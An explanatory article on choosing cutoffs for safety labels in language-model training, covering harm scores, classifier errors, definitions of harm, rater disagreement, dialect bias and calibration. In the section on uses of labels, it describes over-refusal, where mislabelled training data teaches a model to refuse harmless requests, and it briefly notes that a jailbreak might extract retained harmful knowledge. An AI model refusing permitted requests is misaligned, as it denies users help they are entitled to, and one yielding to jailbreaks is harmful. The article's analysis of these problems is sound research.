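# Where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable in safety training labels

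## How safety labels are made and used in training

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers make one in two stages. During pretraining, a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make each next token more probable across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, trains the model further on a far smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with the answers a good assistant would give. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 500 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 300,000 short conversations.

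Web text includes abuse, pornography and advice on committing fraud, and a model trained on it may reproduce the abuse or pass on the advice. Developers therefore label training text or prompts as acceptable or unacceptable, and treat the two differently. They can do this in pretraining, fine-tuning or both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes using automated filters to remove sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, then separately fine-tuning the model for safety.

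### From a web page to a label

Minder and colleagues used a collection of about 500 million documents. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, gives each document a harm score, a number for how likely or how severe the harm in it is. The scale here has six steps, from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) defines each one. Mild swearing scores 1. Minor insults and casual medical advice with no disclaimer score 2. Stereotypes about a social group and brief mentions of weapons, crime or self-harm score 3. Slurs and encouragement of self-harm score 4, and threats and instructions for illegal acts score 5. A document gets the highest score that applies, not the sum.

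To turn the page's score into a label, the developer picks a cutoff (or threshold), the lowest score that counts as unacceptable. Minder and colleagues set theirs at 3. If the forum page contains one minor insult, it scores 2 and is labeled acceptable, but if someone on it mentions a stabbing, it may well score 3 and be labeled unacceptable.

Of the documents in that collection, 77.4% scored 0, 9.7% scored 1, 8.2% scored 2, and 4.7% scored 3 or more. The cutoff was 3, so 4.7% were labelled unacceptable. With a cutoff of 2, it would have been 12.9%, nearly three times the share.

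A cutoff is strict if it labels more material unacceptable and lenient if it labels less. The words need pinning down because scales run in both directions. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1, and discarded documents that scored above the cutoff. They tried five cutoffs between 0.95 and 0.3, and 0.3 was the strictest. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored how acceptable a text was and kept what lay above the cutoff, so for them a higher number was stricter. (Scores between 0 and 1 look like probabilities. Whether 0.8 really means an 80% chance of harm is a question of calibration.)

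### Where the scores come from

Human raters are the usual standard for safety labels, but they are slow. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), two experienced raters independently labeled 491 web pages. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so even specialists with written guidelines disagree on some pages. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a way to save human time, in which three small classifiers score every prompt and only those with an average predicted harm between 0.35 and 0.65 go to people.

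The question raters answer also matters. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers, the label marks the *safer* of the two, which may still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini rechecked 43,452 such pairs and rated 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe.

Filtering by keyword takes almost no computation. C4, a widely used web collection, excludes every page that contained any word from a list of obscenities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages by topic and found only 31% of them in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups held medical, scientific, legal and political text. Even a keyword filter has a score, the number of listed words on the page, and a cutoff, which was one for C4. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) required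 two, and in one version of its filter a classifier then rechecked those pages.

Small trained classifiers cost more than a word list and much less than a person. The developer collects thousands of labelled examples, and the classifier learns to separate acceptable text from unacceptable text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is not given the written policy behind the labels and can only infer it from the examples. A large language model can apply the policy directly. The developer puts the rules and the text in the prompt, and the model returns a decision with reasons. Developers can change the rules by editing the prompt, without retraining, and can start from ready-made policies such as those in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). This method takes more computing time, and OpenAI found that classifiers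 trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

Most projects use these sources in sequence. Mendu and colleagues tuned a prompt for the large model GPT-4 Omni against their raters' labels, ran it over three million pages, and trained a small classifier on about 253,000 of the results. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. Both the prompt and the classifier made mistakes on news pages that report a hateful remark without endorsing it.

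### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is acceptable material labelled unacceptable. One model that Maini and colleagues tried out gave a 4 to a student's article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. A false negative is the reverse, unacceptable material labelled acceptable. The other terms are easiest to follow with invented counts for 10,000 documents:

| | Truly unacceptable | Truly acceptable | Total |
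|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled unacceptable | 240 | 260 (false positives) | 500 |
| Labelled acceptable | 60 (false negatives) | 9,440 | 9,500 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of unacceptable material before any classifier runs, here 300 in 10,000, or 3%. This is realistic, since Mendu and colleagues estimated that between 2.1% and 4.1% of pages in three large web collections were toxic. The acceptance rate is the share of all material labelled acceptable, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged material that is unacceptable, 240 out of 500, or 48%. Recall is the share of unacceptable material that is flagged, 240 out of 300, or 80%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.60 here and always lies closer to the lower of the two.

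A stricter cutoff might flag 1,000 documents and catch 285 of the 300 bad ones. Recall rises to 95%, but precision drops to 28.5% because 715 harmless documents now carry the wrong label. The acceptance rate falls to 90%, while prevalence stays at 3% because the documents are the same. F1 falls to 0.44, but a developer might still prefer this cutoff if they worry more about the 60 bad documents missed at the earlier cutoff than about the 455 extra false alarms. Maini and colleagues made that choice when they ran two classifiers on each page, kept the higher score, and tuned for recall even though this lowered F1 somewhat.

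The table's column headings refer to what is "truly" unacceptable, but in practice another labeller decides that. Longpre and colleagues warn that when they call a document toxic, they mean only that a classifier flagged it. To check their labels, Minder and colleagues had a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore samples of the flagged documents. Of the documents originally scored 3, it put 85% below the cutoff. Of 975 originally scored 5, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, including source code, safety data sheets and domain registration records. Weighting these results by how common each score was gives a precision below 40% at the cutoff, even if every document scored 4 deserved its label. Recall is unknown because the audit didn't sample documents from below the cutoff.

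A high F1 score can mislead for a similar reason. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On test documents written by a language model, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.96 and a small fine-tuned classifier reached 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining dataset, so they tried a prompted classifier as a second check after the small one. The combination filtered real pretraining text worse than the small classifier did alone. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used to measure F1.

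### Three uses of a label

What a mistake costs depends on what the developer does with the label.

Filtering leaves material labelled unacceptable out of training. In Korbak and colleagues' version, a document contributes to the training objective as usual if its average score is above the cutoff, and otherwise contributes nothing. A false positive therefore removes a harmless text and whatever the model would have learned from it, while a false negative is trained on like any other document. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that a pool with "0%" unsafe images is 0% only according to the labeller used to build it. Models trained on such pools still produced unsafe images, and one possible reason is that the filter had missed some unsafe images in the training data.

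Conditional training keeps all the material but tags each piece with its label. The developer later uses the acceptable tag to prompt the model for acceptable text. A false positive does less damage here, because the model still trains on the harmless text and only becomes somewhat less likely to write that way when given the acceptable tag. A false negative is more of a problem, because it puts harmful text behind the tag that the developer will use to ask for good behaviour. Chen and colleagues note that the model still acquires the harmful knowledge, and that a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round safety training) might draw it out. Perfect labels would not remove this problem.

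The label can also determine which prompts a model learns to refuse. In fine-tuning, developers pair prompts labelled unacceptable with a polite refusal and the rest with a helpful answer. The prompts may come from purpose-built datasets or from the web text itself. Maini and colleagues, for example, turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. A false negative trains the model to help with a harmful request, while a false positive trains it to refuse a harmless one. Enough false positives produce over-refusal, in which the model refuses requests that only resemble harmful ones.

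The effects of labeling errors at a single cutoff can vary widely depending on how the labels are used. Minder and colleagues mainly used their labels to add comments to documents. Into each document scored 3 or more, they inserted a short comment on the values at stake, in the voice of a well-behaved assistant. Their precision was low, so most of these comments landed on text that did not need one. They accepted this because a false positive only added a superfluous comment, while a false negative left a document without a comment it needed. For comparison, they also trained a model that learned nothing from the documents scored 3 or more. In that run, the same false positives removed harmless text from training, as part of the 27.6 billion tokens that the cutoff excluded.

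Moving a cutoff affects some material more than other material. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports on a classifier, Jev, that screened prompts before they reached a chat model. Although this is not training, the arithmetic is the same. Prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, had an average harm score of 0.98, and the chat model answered few of them at almost any cutoff. Harmful prompts from XSTest, a set that mixes safe and unsafe requests, averaged 0.87, and many more of them got through as the cutoff became more lenient. A cutoff of 0.74 gave the best F1 score, but a different one might let through fewer harmful answers while keeping wrongful refusals at a tolerable rate.

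Developers can change the cutoff of a filter in front of a chat model in an afternoon, but in training the choice of cutoff shapes the model's weights, and undoing it can require retraining. The questions are where to set the cutoff and how moving it changes what the model learns.

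## What "acceptable" is taken to mean

A cutoff can only separate texts by whatever their score measures. Developers measure at least four properties that they call safety. Topic is what a text is about, such as pathogens or weapons. Knowledge is what it teaches, such as a working method for making a poison. Manner is how it treats people, for example with insults or slurs. Intent is what the writer wants to achieve with it, whether it is a web page or a user's request.

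A bomb threat with instructions attached has all four properties, but most text doesn't. Some scales still combine several properties in one score, as the six-step scale of Maini and colleagues does with topic, manner and knowledge. Even a brief mention of weapons scores 3 on that scale, so a developer who sets the cutoff there bans the whole topic, perhaps without meaning to.

Mendu and colleagues tried to separate topic from intent. They labelled a page "topical" if it discussed a sensitive subject without promoting harm, such as a tutorial on ethical hacking, and "toxic" if it promoted harm, such as a detailed guide to financial fraud. In FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, they labelled 10.6% of pages topical and 3.9% toxic. If the aim was to remove only toxic pages, a filter that detected sensitive topics perfectly would therefore be wrong about nearly three of every four pages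 it removed.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to five texts, assuming a classifier that measures the property without error.

| | Topic | Knowledge | Manner | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-health advice on avoiding a pathogen | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| News report that quotes a slur | Reject | Accept | Depends on whether quoted words count | Accept |
| Novel with a violent scene | Reject | Accept, unless the scene doubles as instructions | Depends on whether a character's threats count | Accept |
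| Vaccine paper | Reject | Depends on the laboratory methods it describes | Accept | Accept |
| Security tutorial | Reject | Reject if it shows a working attack | Accept | Accept |

Each definition suits a different harm. The topic definition rejects all five and the intent definition accepts all five. Intent seems to work better here, but it would also accept a dangerous method published by a well-meaning author, and a model that learns the method can pass it on to someone who means harm. The knowledge definition covers that risk, but it rejects some tutorials and perhaps some vaccine papers, whose methods are dual-use (they serve both legitimate and harmful ends). It would also accept long passages of racist abuse, because they don't teach anyone how to do anything.

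Intent is also hard to detect. Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier that reached an F1 of 0.91 on toxic sexual content but only 0.51 on hate and violence, where the label often depends on whether a page endorses what it reports.

Philosophers of language distinguish between *using* a word to say something and *mentioning* it, as when someone quotes a slur to talk about the word or about another person's use of it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested classifiers on hateful or false statements paired with replies that rebut them, often by repeating part of them. One reply repeats the phrase "an experimental gene therapy" to explain that a vaccine isn't one. The toxicity score of Perspective API, the classifier Longpre and colleagues used, flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and missed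 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, the best model in the test, flagged 8.9% and missed 20%. Newer models may well do better. Across the replies to both hateful and false statements, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had mistaken mention for use, and 4.5% of those where it had got the distinction right.

### The wrong score at every cutoff

Suppose a topic classifier scores a vaccine paper at 0.9 and a vaguely worded request for a poison at 0.6. A cutoff of 0.5 rejects both, a cutoff of 0.7 rejects only the paper, and a cutoff of 0.95 accepts both. No cutoff accepts the paper and rejects the request, because it would have to be above 0.9 and no higher than 0.6. The same problem arises whenever a harmless text scores higher than a harmful one. Moving the cutoff changes which mistakes the developer makes, but ranking the two texts correctly requires a different score.

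Perspective wrongly flagged 20% of the rebuttals and missed 37% of the hateful statements. A more lenient cutoff would have spared some of the rebuttals but could only have added to the missed hateful statements. Changing the definition can also lead to more misses. Perspective's separate score for insults flagged just 4.4% of the rebuttals but missed 61% of the hateful statements, since a statement can be hateful without containing an ordinary insult.

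Developers may not notice which definition they have chosen, because tools that behave very differently have similar names. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Two were word lists. The most common matches on one were sexual words, while those on the other included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". Two of the trained classifiers were about equally strict, flagging 2,155 and 2,649 sentences, but the first flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the second flagged.

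They also tested "quality" filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source. For one filter, that source was pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It removed 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that the word lists and classifiers had flagged as harmful. Well-written text can be harmful, so a filter for good writing is a poor substitute for any of the four definitions.

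### Who bears the errors

False positives are more common for some people's writing than for others'. Two experiments from 2021 showed this for language models, using systems that are now very old.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (internal weights) on C4, and then trained others on versions of C4 that they had filtered with Perspective, the smallest of which kept 22% of the documents. They compared the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next token, on text about or by different groups. Filtering raised the loss on everything, so the evidence of uneven harm lies in the differences between groups:

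- The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well (a loss of 3.41 for both). After filtering, the loss rose more for the women.
- Sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict of any ethnic group's, at 3.46 against 3.68 for European Americans. Filtering harmed them the most, so it did more than worsen an existing weakness.
- Tweets in African-American English started with a higher loss than tweets in White-aligned English, 5.53 against 4.77, and the gap widened.

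Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of making GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, less toxic. One was further training on comments labelled non-toxic, and the other three used a classifier or a second model to control what GPT-2 wrote. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and rises as prediction gets worse. With one of these three, perplexity on harmless tweets rose by a factor of 2.1 for tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

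They also varied the strength of another steering method, and the disparity grew as the steering got stronger. Without this steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is too extreme to support much of a conclusion about ordinary filters, and steering strength is not a training cutoff.

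Xu and colleagues blame the labels. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Abusive text also often names the group it attacks, so a classifier learns to associate the group's name with toxicity. As a result, the toxicity score unintentionally depends in part on who wrote the text or whom it is about.

Later audits give a more mixed picture. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up, about 128,000 in each sample. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from post-colonial countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Perspective, with a lenient cutoff of 0.8, removed nearly the same share of every group, between 0.11% and 0.13%. Some of the larger gaps may be intended, since the occupation that the filters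 removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The method excludes anyone without an entry in the reference data, and it doesn't measure differences by dialect.

Dialect still causes labeling errors in 2026. *Not Safe for All* (2026) describes a test of image-generator safety filters on 4,616 prompts in Standard American English and versions of each in five other dialects. One filter gave harmless prompts much higher toxicity scores when they were in African-American English. OpenAI's moderation classifier made the opposite mistake and missed harmful prompts in that dialect. A more lenient cutoff for dialect would improve the first filter but make the second worse. Fine-tuning can add its own bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work that found reward models, which score a model's answers during training, to be about 4% less accurate on texts in African-American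 English.

Welbl and colleagues note that members of a group may use reclaimed slurs harmlessly among themselves, but they don't think a language model should write these words, since a model isn't a member of any group. The same sentence can therefore be acceptable from its author and unacceptable from the model. A filter that makes only one decision about each sentence can't capture this difference.

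### When raters disagree

People often disagree about what is unsafe, so a developer can't simply check a classifier against their judgment. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 104 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations in which someone was trying to provoke a chatbot. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A safety expert also labelled every conversation, and disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. Only the expert said "unsafe" in 30% of the conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. Using the majority's labels instead of the expert's would therefore raise the acceptance rate by 26 percentage points.

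Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the causes of disagreement by fitting a simple set of rules to each rater's labels in the same dataset. Some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the user's messages as well as the chatbot's last reply. Others were working from a policy that didn't say whether changing the subject was a safe enough response to a hateful remark. Demographic groups also differed in ways that seemed to reflect their values. Better instructions can fix the misunderstandings and a clearer policy can fill the gaps, but neither removes differences in values. Replacing the people with AI models doesn't produce agreement either. When five language models labelled answers about drugs and weapons, every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples.

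Raters often see the same thing in a text but draw the line in different places. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied social media posts that three people had each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. They had also highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 58% of the cases where one rater chose "hateful" and another "offensive", at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Careless reading is unlikely to explain that, although three raters per post are too few to rule it out.

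*DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, has an even clearer example. Its four raters ranked the categories of harmful prompts in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, but their median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, as if each had a personal cutoff.

What people consider unsafe depends to some extent on where they come from. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) divided raters into four groups by their country's results in the World Values Survey. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were probably unsafe to a majority of exactly one group. With a stricter statistical test, the figure fell to about 3%. One such item was an angry comment about the Catholic Church. All five raters from one group of countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from another group did.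 The estimate is rough because few datasets have enough raters from each group. Of 1,062 candidate studies, only eight reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from.

### Turning several opinions into one label

A developer who has several ratings for each text usually needs one label, and the rule for combining them acts as a second cutoff. Suppose three raters score 100 texts from 0 to 5, and 3 or more counts as unacceptable:

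| Three raters' scores | Texts | Majority | Average | Strictest rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 70 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 1, 1, 5 | 12 | Accept | Accept (2.3) | Reject |
| 2, 2, 5 | 6 | Accept | Reject (3.0) | Reject |
| 0, 3, 3 | 5 | Reject | Accept (2.0) | Reject |
| 4, 4, 5 | 7 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| **Acceptance rate** | | **88%** | **87%** | **70%** |

Taking the strictest rater's view lowers the acceptance rate by 18 points compared with a majority vote. The majority and the average give almost the same rate but label 11 of the texts differently, so a model can learn different things from two datasets with equal acceptance rates.

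The number of raters matters as well. If 10% of people would reject a text, perhaps because it insults a group they belong to, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will reject it only 2.8% of the time, so a majority vote will rarely reflect the minority's view. The strictest-rater rule becomes stricter with each added rater, because the chance that at least one rejects the text rises from 27% with three raters (1 − 0.9³) to 65% with ten.

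In *DisaBench*, the raters disagreed on 143 of 525 pairs of prompts and answers. Of the pairs they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth rater settled the disputes, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which brought the overall harmful share to 23.6% and the acceptance rate to 76.4%. The acceptance rate would have been 60% if every disputed pair had counted as harmful and 87% if they had all counted as safe.

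Published datasets differ in how much agreement among raters they require for a label. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a majority vote among at least three people, who agreed about 74% of the time. For *Bielik Guard* (2026), a set of Polish safety classifiers, a text belonged to a harmful category if 60% of raters put it there. *LionGuard* (2024), which describes a classifier for Singapore, used three language models as raters and required all three to label a text unsafe. In its tests, this rule was more accurate than a two-of-three vote.

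Even a sensible quality check, such as dropping inconsistent raters, can change what gets labeled acceptable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters who judged harm more consistently also judged content more harmful overall. If that holds elsewhere, dropping inconsistent raters will lower the share of content labeled acceptable.

A single label also doesn't show how close the vote was. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows, in theory and in experiments, that classifiers trained on majority labels give badly calibrated probabilities, and that training on all individual labels improves calibration. Muhumuza and colleagues similarly found that their majority-trained classifier had an average confidence of 0.71 when it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive. A version that modelled each rater separately was no more accurate, but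 its average confidence when wrong was 0.50.

### A value judgement with measurable effects

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that there is no objective fact about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. Two people can agree on what a post means and who might see it, and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. More data about the post wouldn't settle the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues argue that a more detailed policy wouldn't either, because someone has to decide the details, and that decision often favours one group's values. *Bielik Guard* openly accepts this and treats safety as a matter of social consensus. On this view, a majority vote is a choice, even though it looks like a measurement.

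The argument is convincing for the contested cases, but it doesn't make every label a matter of opinion. Some disagreement is plain error. Aroyo and colleagues discarded 19 of their original 123 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. And once a developer has chosen a definition and a cutoff, their effect on a model can be measured. People who disagree about whether a slur in a novel is acceptable can still agree that filtering raised the loss on text about women more than on text about men, and by how much, even if they disagree about how much the difference matters.

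But the measurement has to be independent of the label. Welbl and colleagues found that when Perspective scored an output from their most strictly filtered model above 0.5, the output contained the word "gay" 30.2% of the time. Human raters judged most of the high-scoring outputs from the strongly detoxified models to be harmless. By Perspective's scores, the most strictly filtered model also had a 22% chance of producing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts after a tweet in African-American English, compared with 14% after one in White-aligned English. When people rated samples of this model's output, they found very little toxicity after either dialect and no clear difference between the two.

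## Calibration and base rates: choosing a cutoff when harmful material is rare

Most web pages are harmless, and so are most requests to chatbots. Even a classifier that mislabels only a small share of harmless texts can therefore raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a developer has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are harmful, so that prevalence is 1%. To keep the arithmetic short, the classifier gives only three different scores:

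| Harm score | Harmful documents | Harmless documents | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.947 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.375 | 90 | 14,850 | 0.60% |
| 0.012 | 10 | 79,200 | 0.013% |

A lenient cutoff of 0.5 rejects the first row, and a strict cutoff of 0.2 rejects the first two. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that a cutoff rejects.

| | Lenient (0.5) | Strict (0.2) |
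|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 94.2% | 79.2% |
| Harmful share of the accepted documents | 0.106% | 0.013% |

With a false positive rate of 5%, the lenient cutoff wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless documents, more than five times the 900 harmful documents it catches. The strict cutoff leaves about an eighth as much harmful text in the accepted data but discards another 14,850 harmless documents. Precision falls as harmful material gets rarer, and at a prevalence of 0.1% the lenient cutoff's precision would be 1.8%.

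Developers often test classifiers on data with far more harmful text than they will meet in use. On a test set that is half harmful, this classifier would have a precision of 94.7% and an F1 of 0.92 at the lenient cutoff. On the 100,000 documents its F1 is 0.26, although nothing about the classifier has changed. (Test documents can also differ in kind from real ones, as Chen and colleagues suspected of their synthetic ones.)

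### What calibration means and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are unacceptable. The classifier in the example is badly calibrated for these documents, because only 15.4% of those it scores at 0.947 are harmful.

A reliability curve shows such gaps. The developer groups labelled items with similar scores and plots the share of each group that is harmful against the group's average score. A calibrated classifier's points lie along the diagonal. In the example, all three points lie below it, so the scores overstate the harm. Many studies instead plot accuracy against the classifier's confidence in its own verdict. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) gives the usual reading of this plot, which is that a curve below the diagonal means overconfidence and a curve above it means underconfidence.

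Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the curve into one number. It is the average gap between the two quantities, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of items in group *m*, *N* is the total, *a*ₘ is the observed share and *c*ₘ is the average score. For the example's three rows, the weighted gaps are 0.046, 0.055 and 0.010, which add up to an ECE of 0.11.

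That figure gives little weight to the 79-percentage-point gap in the top group, because the group holds under 6% of the documents. ECE also doesn't measure whether a classifier can tell harmful texts from harmless ones. A classifier that gave every document a score of 0.01 would have an ECE of zero at 1% prevalence but would be useless as a filter. Calibration is always measured against somebody's labels, so a classifier fitted to noisy labels can at best predict what the labeller would say.

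### Correcting a score for prevalence

The three scores in the example are perfectly calibrated for data that is half harmful. In a test set with 50,000 documents of each kind, the classifier would give the top score to 45,000 harmful documents and 2,500 harmless ones, so 94.7% of the documents with that score would be harmful. The entire 11% error comes from using the classifier on data with a different prevalence of harmful material.

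The correction is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a document is harmful, given its score, are the prior odds (the odds before anyone looks at the document) multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which says how much more often harmful documents get that score than harmless ones. A change in prevalence alters the prior odds and leaves the likelihood ratio alone. So:

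new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If a classifier was calibrated on data where half the examples were harmful, a score of 0.9 means only about an 8% probability of harm when the prevalence is 1%. The score gives odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9 at the old prevalence. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99, so the new odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1/12. Charles Elkan gave an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The new prevalence is often unknown, but Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) showed how to estimate it from unlabelled data. Their method corrects the scores using a guessed prevalence, averages the corrected scores to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess settles.

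A guard model (a classifier that screens prompts and answers) can have an assumption about prevalence built into its scores. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built one that estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe. Its score *s* is the logarithm of the ratio of the first estimate to the second. To convert *s* to a probability, they assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, and they trained the model on 40,000 examples with equal numbers of each. At 1% prevalence, a developer would have to subtract log 99, about 4.6, from *s* before converting it. They kept a cutoff of 0.5 for every guard they compared because, they say, the true proportion is often unknown.

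The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed. If the web contains a kind of harmless text that was missing from the classifier's training data, the likelihood ratio changes as well. The safety data sheets and domain registration records that Minder and colleagues found among their "severe" documents may be an example. The correction helps the developer interpret a cutoff, but it doesn't change the order of the documents, so it can't improve the precision available at a given recall.

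### The cost rule

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a text is harmful, *C*_FP the cost of a false positive and *C*_FN the cost of a false negative. Accepting the text has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_FN, because it does damage only if the text is harmful. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP. Rejection is cheaper when *p* × *C*_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP, which rearranges to:

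reject when *p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

Elkan's paper derives this rule too. If both mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5. If a false negative is 100 times as bad as a false positive, the cutoff is 1/101, just under 1%.

Applying the rule to the example requires the true shares from the last column of the first table, since the raw scores are uncalibrated. Rejecting the top row is worthwhile only if missing a harmful document is more than 5.5 times as bad as losing a harmless one (4,950 divided by 900). Rejecting the middle row as well is worthwhile only if it is more than 165 times as bad (14,850 divided by 90). So a developer who thinks the ratio is 10 should use the lenient cutoff, and one who thinks it is 1,000 should use the strict one. A developer who considers the two mistakes equally bad should not filter at all, because even the lenient cutoff removes more harmless documents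 than harmful ones.

F1 cannot determine which cutoff to use, because it doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is. The lenient cutoff has an F1 of 0.26 and the strict one 0.09, whether the harmful documents are mildly rude or explain how to make nerve gas.

A default cutoff also implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, though few people would guess the ratio from the cutoff alone. If a classifier was calibrated on data that was half harmful, but only 1% of the material it now scores is harmful, a score of 0.5 means a 1% chance of harm. A developer who leaves the cutoff at 0.5 is then acting as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which may be the right ratio.

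The harm done by a labeling error depends on how the label is used, so a cutoff that suited the comments of Minder and colleagues may be too strict for a filter. The rule also assumes that an error on any given document does a fixed amount of harm, and it adds these amounts up. That is reasonable for a guard that handles one request at a time, but less so for training data. Losing one chemistry page out of thousands may have no effect on a model, but losing all of them may keep it from learning chemistry.

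In practice, the developer also has to estimate how many harmful documents the cutoff misses, which takes a lot of labelling when they are rare. In the example, 10 of the 79,210 documents with the lowest score are harmful. Suppose people check 500 of these 79,210 at random and find no harmful ones. With 95% confidence, that rules out a harmful share above roughly 0.6%, but 0.6% of 79,210 is about 475 documents. The check therefore can't rule out a recall as low as 68%, although the strict cutoff's true recall is 99%.

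### How well calibrated guard models are

Most evidence on the calibration of safety classifiers comes from guard models. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured nine of them on a dozen public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on answers (MD-Judge). The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Several guards, including WildGuard, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified. The researchers left out moderation APIs because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Perspective, whose scores Longpre and colleagues cut at values from 0.3 to 0.95, is one such service.

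The averages include widely different results for the same model. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. An early version of Meta's Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on answers written by the chat model Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers written by another model, Solar. A model can also classify accurately and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts that used jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

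Newer guards are somewhat better calibrated. Lek and colleagues tested 13 on seven datasets, and average ECE ranged from 8.8% for their own model to 25.8% for the smallest version of IBM's Granite Guardian. Qwen3Guard 8B, which was best at ranking texts by harm, had an ECE of 13.8%. Comparing the two studies is risky, though, because WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset was 33.8% in the first and 20.6% in the second, and it isn't clear why.

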